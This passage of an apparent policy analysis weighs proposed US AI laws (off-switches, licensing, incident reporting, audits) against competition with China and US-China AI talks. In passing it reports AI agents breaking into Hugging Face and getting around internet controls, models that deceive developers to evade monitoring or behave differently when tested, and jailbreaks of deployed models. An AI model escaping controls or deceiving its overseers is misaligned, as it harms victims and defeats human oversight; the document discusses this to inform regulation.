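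|---|---|---|
| 99% of the old speed | 400 months | 800 months |
| 95% | 80 months | 160 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 80 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0% (a complete pause) | 4 months | 8 months |

This calculation assumes that China neither speeds up nor slows down, that the rule affects every leading American developer equally, and that the two countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. To the extent that Chinese developers copy American work, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer. If American developers worked at 90% speed and Chinese developers slowed by half as much, a 4-month lead would last 80 months instead of 40.

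Using AI to build better AI could have the opposite effect, because a developer slowed by a rule would also have weaker models to help with its research. The formula would then underestimate how much the rule would shrink the American lead.

### Where reporting, an off-switch and licensing fit

A duty to report incidents would barely reduce the American lead. A few employees would write the reports, and developers would not have to wait for an answer before training or releasing a model.

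An off-switch would take some engineering work at first and some maintenance afterwards. If it permanently took up 1% of a developer's research effort, and progress slowed by the same proportion, a 4-month lead would last more than 30 years. H.R. 9917 would not add a waiting period.

An order to switch off a model would interrupt the developer's sales, and it would also slow the developer's research if its own researchers relied on the model. But the other American companies could continue their work.

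Licensing could shrink or erase the American lead. A three-month review before each release would reduce a 4-month lead to one month, and a six-month review would put China two months ahead. These figures assume that developers keep working during the review. If they also needed permission to begin training, and stood idle for three months of every year, they would progress at 75% of their old speed and lose a 4-month lead in 16 months.

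How much a licensing system would shorten the lead therefore depends heavily on its details. Trump's voluntary arrangement lets the government see a model up to 30 days before release, which would shorten the lead by at most a month. A license that the government had to grant or refuse within 30 days would have the same effect.

A delay before release also matters less for military purposes than these figures suggest. A developer waiting for approval still has the model, and could let the Pentagon use it if the law allowed. Only a rule that slowed research would reduce the military lead.

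### What compliance would cost

The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates what a bill would cost private companies only after a committee approves it. H.R. 9917 has not reached that stage, so there is no official figure.

In 2021, the European Commission estimated that under its AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk AI system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value. But the estimate was for products such as software that ranks job applicants, so we can learn little from it about the cost of an off-switch for a frontier model.

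As a rough estimate, if a developer needed 20 full-time employees at $500,000 each to maintain the switch, write reports and deal with CISA, compliance would cost $10 million a year. That would be 2% of AI revenue for a company that barely met the bill's revenue test, and 0.02% for one with $47 billion in revenue. Larger companies can bear a fixed cost more easily, so a very low revenue threshold could protect them from new competitors.

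### What studies of earlier regulation found

Research on other industries shows that regulation can reduce innovation. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French companies in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). In France, many labor rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. They found that companies just below that size were less likely to innovate, and increased their innovation less when demand for their products grew, presumably because growth would have brought them under the rules. They fitted a model to the data and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%.

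If an AI law slowed frontier progress by the same amount, a 4-month lead would last about 74 months. But the French effect came largely from companies avoiding growth, and few AI developers would give up $500 million in revenue to avoid maintaining an off-switch. The French rules also mainly discouraged small improvements and had little effect on radical inventions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, had larger effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Some of the apps that left may have handled data in ways the law was meant to stop, but the fall in new apps is harder to count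 as a benefit.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less data processing.

These studies are a good reason to be careful with broad rules. The GDPR reached even the smallest app developers and changed companies' everyday handling of data. An off-switch law with a high threshold would do neither, so it would probably cost much less. Licensing could be more like the GDPR, especially if it applied to small developers.

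### What the 2026 interruptions cost

Anthropic's financial losses during the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 are hard to estimate because customers could switch to the company's older models. Some of the disruption continued after Fable 5 returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained that the model refused to answer basic biology questions, and that Anthropic expected some routine coding tasks to go to an older model.

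The suspension also briefly reduced the American lead in publicly available models. GLM-5.2 came out four days after the order. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley praised it for matching Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 at agent tasks, while the government was still debating what to do about Fable 5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 at 51 on the Artificial Analysis index that week and Fable 5 at 60. Anthropic still had Fable 5, so the order took away customers' access to it but did not give China the lead.

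Foreign customers' loss of trust may be the larger harm. DeepLearning.AI argues that countries which see Washington limit access to the best models have a strong incentive to build their own or find less restrictive partners. Foreign governments were uneasy enough that Rubio told American diplomats to respond. This is evidence of worry, but it would take sales figures or canceled contracts to show that customers left. Customers also choose Chinese models because they are cheap. The Decoder reports that Cursor, an American coding company, built one of its models on a Chinese open-weight model, even though no foreign government could have cut off its access to American ones.

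The laboratories imposed other interruptions on themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week August pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, after another agent got around its internet controls, OpenAI paused training that let its most capable models use tools. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

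In the calculation above, a complete two-week stop by every American developer would shorten the lead by half a month. The August pauses were partial, so they should have shortened it by less, and they had no obvious effect on the rankings. American companies released enough new models between July and mid-September to push Kimi K3 from third place to ninth, and the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was wide in late November.

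The lead might have grown more without the pauses, and some of its growth may have come from Chinese developers losing access to rented chips and finding it harder to copy American models over the same months. But since the lead lasted through several weeks of interrupted training, the work of building an off-switch would almost certainly not eliminate it.

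## Does China restrain its own AI, and can the two countries slow down together?

China's government controls what AI companies may offer the public much more tightly than the American government does. But its binding rules mainly concern content and social stability, and they leave developers largely free to train more powerful models. So the claim that China will not restrain its own AI is wrong about chatbots, though so far it is mostly right about frontier research.

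### What Chinese rules demand before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet and online speech, writes most of the country's AI rules, often with other ministries. Four sets of binding rules matter most.

| Rules on | In force since | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register the algorithm and file a self-assessment | Within 10 working days of launch |
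| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Assess the service's security and register it | Before launch, in practice |
| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2025 | Mark content visibly and in the file's hidden data | Whenever a service produces or spreads such content |
| Human-like AI services | July 2026 | Protect users from deception, dependence and self-harm | While the service operates |

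The registration duties apply to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which officials interpret broadly enough to include most popular chatbots.

The generative AI rules are the most relevant to the race with America because they can delay a release. In 2024 a national standards committee set out how companies should assess their services. Its document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of privacy. A company should test its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

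The same document tells companies to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no test for these abilities. A model could therefore pass by avoiding forbidden political subjects, even if it was dangerously good at hacking.

The rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, come closer to requiring human override. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required a person to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Protecting a vulnerable user from a chatbot is a very different problem from stopping a model that has escaped its developer's control.

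The generative AI rules also exempt companies and laboratories that do not offer their systems to the public in China. OpenAI's research prototype, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, would have been exempt if a Shanghai company had built it.

### Can Beijing switch a model off?

Chinese officials can take a public AI service offline more easily than DHS could under H.R. 9917. If a company breaks the generative AI rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. They don't have to wait for deaths or a loss of control. The company must also stop its model from producing illegal content, retrain it if necessary, and restrict or suspend users who break the law.

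The Cybersecurity Law gives the State Council, China's cabinet, the much cruder power to approve restrictions on network communications in a particular area to protect national security or deal with a serious threat to public order. Like section 706 of America's Communications Act, this power could isolate a hosted model from its users without stopping the model. Even before the law existed, the Chinese government cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009.

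China also has faster reporting deadlines. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report significant cyber incidents within an hour, and most other network operators have four hours. An AI agent that broke into a company's servers could trigger this duty. The House bill would allow 15 days, but it would cover some incidents that the Chinese rules might not cover, such as a model hiding its intentions from a monitor.

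Most Chinese provisions on losing control of AI are guidance. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, treats loss of control as a risk and recommends that people keep the final say over AI systems, but a company faces no penalty for ignoring it. None of the four sets of rules requires a frontier developer to maintain a tested off-switch or be able to halt a training run.

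### Enforcement and the developers' own precautions

The CAC does enforce its rules. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. But the campaign concentrated on problems like face-swapping tools, unregistered services and false information, so it offers little evidence about how officials handle dangerous abilities.

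Chinese developers have promised to do more than the law requires. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that cover testing, data security and research on frontier risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with warning thresholds for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The framework resembles the safety policies of American developers and, like them, is voluntary.

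Outside evaluations suggest that individual Chinese companies have taken weak precautions. In September 2025, CAISI found that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu an F for safety, while its highest grade for any company was a C+. Those grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may underrate a developer that takes precautions privately. They are also more than a year old, and both companies have since released several models.

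### A regulated industry or a free one?

There is good evidence that regulation already burdens China's AI companies. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that getting approval took months, partly because officials did not clearly explain why the first attempt had failed. American developers need no comparable approval to release a chatbot. The Chinese government has also been willing to hurt profitable technology companies for political reasons. For example, it approved no new video games from late July 2021 until April 2022.

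The other reading is that these rules do little to slow China in the race that worries Congress. The wait for registration is only a one-time delay, because a developer can train its next model while it waits.

Beijing has relaxed its rules when they threatened to hold the industry back. The draft generative AI rules of April 2023 would have required training data and output to be accurate. The final version, three months later, required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and added the exemption for services not offered to the public. The State Council also dropped a comprehensive AI law from its legislative plan in 2025 after listing one in each of the previous two years.

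The second reading is more convincing about training, and the first about public services. Together they make a weak argument against an American off-switch law, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under rules that are in some ways more burdensome than H.R. 9917. But China's example gives no assurance that Beijing would match an American pause.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

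After Trump's state visit to China in May, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. Officials from the two countries had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but this was the first dialogue under the trade mechanism.

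President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists agreements to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes the same two arrangements but calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI). It says both leaders agreed to use that term, but China's list does not mention this and uses "AI". Neither document mentions slower development, duties for developers or a power to shut models down.

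The channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but it is unclear which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposes using it when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

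Triolo's version would be more useful in the early hours of an incident, when nobody knows how much harm an agent will do. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese hospital instead. China's government would have seen an attack from American computers. OpenAI took nine days to link the real attack to its agents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A channel would let American officials deny responsibility quickly, but the denial would be of little use until they knew which company's agents were involved.

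Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The leaders did not put this in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. President Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 covered only human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it was firmer because both governments published it.

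China's account of the Shenzhen meeting is broader. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The governments scheduled another session of the dialogue for 27 November, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested a more ambitious agenda in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that included a shared definition of a major risk, deadlines for reporting a loss of control, and consequences for a side that failed to report one. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers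 must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

### The case for slowing down together

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, argued for a joint slowdown. Amodei returned to the idea in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, which is the only step that needs China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

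A joint slowdown would answer much of the argument that regulation would help China. If the United States leads by four months and both countries stop training for six, it still leads by four months when they start again. Researchers would have six more months to learn how to monitor and control existing models. Each country would also gain protection from an accident in the other, which it can't get by restraining only its own companies.

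Whether each government would want a joint pause depends on what it fears most. If both would rather pause together than race, each mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. If either would prefer to continue secretly while the other pauses, the agreement also needs a penalty for cheating that outweighs the advantage of continuing.

China might also object that a pause would keep it in second place. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the United States tightened its limits on chips and remote computing three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that Bessent said the next day that America "must stay ahead". A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for looser chip controls in return for a pause, and many members of Congress would refuse.

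### Could either side catch the other cheating?

A government can observe some of what a rival needs for a large training run. Satellites can photograph big data centers, which also use a lot of electricity, and only a few manufacturers make advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site and check what they were being used for.

The last part is much harder because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, and a pause on training would presumably let companies keep serving customers. To tell which is happening, inspectors might need to see software records that companies consider trade secrets, and each government would worry about spying.

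Small sites could also hide a large training run. On the assumptions behind the earlier estimate for Tencent's chips, 15,000 H200s could in about 130 days perform as many operations as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The chips alone would draw about 10 megawatts, little enough to hide inside an ordinary commercial data center. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so a secret run of that size would not match today's most advanced models through computing power alone. But developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip, so any limit based on computing power would need regular revision.

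Past arms control treaties have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors visit bases and watch factory gates, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. But missiles are easier to count than AI training runs, and the treaty took years to negotiate.

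If one country cheats on a pause, the harm to the other depends on how soon it notices. Suppose the United States has a four-month lead and stops training, but China secretly continues at half speed. After six months, China has gained three months and the lead is down to one. If American intelligence discovers the cheating after two months and companies resume at once, the lead shrinks by only one month. A short pause that both sides can renew is therefore less risky than a long one, because neither has to trust the other for more than a few months at a time.

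Politics is a bigger obstacle for now. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump said the day after Xi's September visit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told other leaders at the Shenzhen summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". Yet Frudd quotes him as saying, after the summit, that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements are compatible if Trump wants shared safety practices that do not limit how fast companies advance, which would rule out a pause.

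Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI, but mostly on open-source models and help for developing countries. Such cooperation would spread the technology faster. Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and nothing the two governments have announced suggests otherwise.

### Why an off-switch does not have to wait for China

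A long American pause may need a Chinese one, because how much it would disadvantage the United States depends on what China does in the meantime. But if an American model attacks an American hospital, the ability to switch it off is equally useful whether or not Chinese companies can switch off theirs. Keeping the off-switch would also barely slow American developers, whatever China does.

Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead to defend the country against Chinese models, which he blames for any AI-based attack. But American models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Even if most future attacks did come from Chinese models, requiring American developers to keep an off-switch would hardly weaken the country's defense, although a badly judged order to use it could.

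An American law could also make the incident channel work better. Triolo says both governments first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. The US government cannot warn China about an escaped agent if the developer has not reported it. The House bill's reporting deadline is too long for this purpose, because a Chinese victim might blame the US government long before the developer has to report.

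## What could Congress do about AI risks without heavy regulation?

Congress could require AI developers to report serious incidents, publish safety plans, admit outside auditors and keep an off-switch, without making them wait for permission to train or release a model. These duties would take developers little time. But most of them only produce information, which reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

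### A study commission

A commission would require little from developers beyond testimony. It could find gaps in the law, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model released while the commission was still working.

In the last Congress, a 24-member House task force, chaired by Jay Obernolte and co-chaired by Ted Lieu, conducted a general study of AI. The American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), which would combine more than 20 earlier proposals, followed in April. No committee has marked it up, according to Broadband Breakfast. Another general study, like the one Rand Paul proposed in September, would probably repeat much of the task force's work. A commission with a narrower job, such as deciding what evidence should be enough to lift a model's suspension, could be more useful.

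The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has a more practical plan. Lau and colleagues report that after an AI incident, its members would use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find the cause and inform Congress. But a caucus has no subpoena power, so a company could decline to answer.

### Voluntary commitments

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up the arrangement for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

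An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. Industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the final order an important step.

The arrangement could reveal a model that is unusually good at hacking while few people have access to it. But the tests would miss a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help make biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find a problem. It also warns that government files on the models could attract hackers. The order doesn't let officials block a release, because section 3(c) bars using the order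 to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Each company promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
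- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

An audit could catch the kind of mistake OpenAI made in June, when its on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. An auditor might have asked who could overrule those staff. However, the four promises do not include telling the government or the public what the auditor finds. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so one company could choose a much easier examination than another. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

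### Whistleblower protection

Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460, would bar companies from punishing staff who report certain AI dangers to the government, Congress or their own managers. It would protect reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

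The bill requires almost nothing from a company that treats its staff fairly. It could expose a problem that managers know about and want to hide. For example, an OpenAI engineer who thought the June alert justified stopping the test could have told a regulator without breaking a confidentiality agreement. But the bill would not help with a danger that nobody inside the company has noticed, and some employees would still stay silent to protect their careers.

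California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, already includes a narrower protection. It mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an ordinary engineer might not qualify.

The draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has none, so to protect whistleblowers Congress would need to pass H.R. 3460 as well or add its text to the FRONTIER Act. The House Education and Workforce Committee has had H.R. 3460 since May 2025 but has not held a markup.

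### Incident reporting

Under a reporting requirement, the government would learn about failures that companies might prefer to keep quiet. Giella reports that the Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to pass the AI Incident Reporting Act. The FRONTIER Act has its own detailed reporting requirement.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Four kinds of event would count:

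- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or copies them without permission;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The bill excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and only from the deception category. It would fit the Hugging Face attack much better than H.R. 9917, which excludes structured testing in general. OpenAI's report would have been due by 23 July, two days after its public announcement, so the reporting duty would have added little, but it would have mattered if OpenAI had wanted to keep the attack secret.

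Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsors the bill, called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Members of the public could also send reports. Hugging Face could have sent one on 16 July, before anyone knew which company's agents had attacked it. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public, which would be a mistake when the report came from a victim.

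The bill does not define "loss of control", so developers would need guidance on whether the term covers an agent that merely took a forbidden shortcut. California's law is clearer but much narrower. As enacted, it requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and usually gives them 15 days. OpenAI could argue that the loss-of-control category did not cover the Hugging Face attack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January, sets a 72-hour deadline.

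Incident reports also miss dangers that have not yet caused an incident. A policy framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, described by Crowell & Moring, would go further by requiring developers to report dangerous hacking abilities and failures of critical safeguards. This requirement would probably have covered the jailbreak of Fable 5, which might not meet the FRONTIER Act's definition.

### Published safety plans

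A developer that publishes a plan commits to decisions before it is under pressure to release a model. California already requires large developers to publish such plans. The FRONTIER Act would require them nationally and add duties as developers grew.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
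| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough |

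The middle tier depends mostly on spending, so a developer that had raised billions but sold little would still need a safety plan. H.R. 9917 would exempt that developer under its $500 million revenue test.

The plan would have to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects model weights from theft and responds to incidents. It would also have to cover models that only the company's own staff use. Large developers would normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Both requirements would have applied to the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

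A company that ignored its plan could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. It would be harder to deal with a company that followed a weak plan. The under secretary could prevent empty promises by setting minimum requirements, but the quality of those requirements would depend on the department's experts. Companies could black out trade secrets and security details before publishing their plans, but the under secretary would receive the full version.

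### Outside audits

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own plans. Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their plans and safeguards were adequate. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report at least every six months and have access to staff, systems and confidential records.

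That second check could catch a weak plan that an ordinary audit would approve. The verifier would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to say how it would respond. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The main doubt is whether the verifiers would be independent. The developer would choose and pay its verifier, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and Commerce could revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved proved unsafe. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits. This might persuade more firms to accept the work, since one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them, though it would also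 give them less reason to be careful.

There may also be too few qualified firms, and the bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the market every year. The requirement would take time to start. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers would then have a year from the first suitable license to comply. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027 and Commerce took all 180 days, the first deadline would fall no earlier than late August 2028.

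Illinois has acted sooner. Its law, SB 315, differs from California's and New York's mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

### Testing by the government

Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking that private auditors lack. They already examine some models by agreement. But the Congressional Research Service notes that agreements the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover other developers or require the results to be made public.

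The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require testing. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program for models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

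The developer would have to take part before release, but its model would not have to pass. A company could therefore cooperate fully, receive alarming results and still release the model. Even so, this is the heaviest measure short of requiring approval, because a slow request for documents could delay a release. The government would also hold copies of the most valuable models, which thieves could try to steal.

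Testing can miss abilities that appear only after release, when users connect a model to new tools. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

The program would have to suggest oversight options for extreme cases, including nationalisation, so S. 2938 is hard to present as light regulation. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and has not reached the floor. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models, which might be a less intrusive starting point.

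### An off-switch without a government order

Requiring a company to keep an off-switch is light regulation if, as in Kennedy's bill, the company alone decides when to use it. Unlike a report, a working switch could limit the damage during an incident. It wouldn't help if the company noticed the problem too late or refused to use the switch.

Congress could require an off-switch through the FRONTIER Act without creating a separate program. The act would already require safety plans to explain how a company responds to a critical safety incident, and the under secretary would set the minimum requirements. Congress could add a sentence requiring every plan to include a tested off-switch and the warning signs that would lead the company to use it. The annual auditor could then check both.

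### Where light regulation ends

Official approval would require developers to show that a model was safe before selling it. That could keep a dangerous model from the public, which no report or audit can do alone. But it would not cover a model used only inside the company unless officials also had to approve training or internal use, and each added approval would cause more delay. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

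The FRONTIER Act would not require approval, but its emergency power goes well beyond light regulation. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if there were an imminent risk that the model would contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

The company would get some protections that H.R. 9917 lacks. A provisional order would expire within 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. But the company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issued a final one.

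The bill would also make this procedure the "exclusive means" of restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, even for the president. This would limit improvised shutdowns but not prevent all of them. A commerce secretary who cited the danger of foreign military use, as Howard Lutnick reportedly did in June, could argue that the clause did not apply.

### The case for starting light

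The best argument for light regulation is that Congress doesn't yet know which stricter rules would work. It could learn from incident reports and audits which failures are common and which safeguards stop them, while developers continued their work. If audits found few problems, Congress could drop the requirement before companies had built departments to meet it.

Light rules also attract people who disagree about AI in general. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes him as saying Congress must keep pace "without undermining American innovation". The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, although it also wants the government to be able to halt catastrophically risky models. Rep. Lori Trahan's office claims broad support for the FRONTIER Act in *What They're Saying*, but she is a sponsor of the bill and would naturally publicise praise for it.

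Critics who want stronger rules object that reporting records disasters without preventing them. Reporting has helped prevent accidents in aviation, where pilots and other airline staff have sent confidential reports of near misses to a NASA program since 1976. But aviation could learn this way because no single crash was a global catastrophe. If the first major loss of control over AI were irreversible, a report on it would be of little use. Reporting therefore works best for smaller failures, and the definition of an incident needs to include them.

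Lawsuits could give companies a reason to act on what they learn. Two bills, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, would let victims sue AI developers or operators over hacking by AI agents. A developer that had read and ignored a warning in its own audit would then have a weak case before a jury.

People who fear regulation have the opposite complaint, with some reason, that light rules open the way to heavier control. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) warns companies that today's voluntary standards may become binding, and the White House accord includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps". Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the size thresholds but not lower them, so officials could not extend the law to small companies on their own. They could still make the requirements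 for safety plans stricter each year.

The possibility of stricter rules also makes reporting useful. If Congress promised never to act on the reports, the first group of critics would be right.

### Should federal law be a floor or a ceiling?

The hardest dispute over light regulation is about what happens to state laws. A federal ceiling would give developers one national set of duties that states couldn't add to, while a federal floor would set a national minimum and let states be stricter.

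Obernolte and Trahan began with a 269-page draft in June that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preempting state law, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

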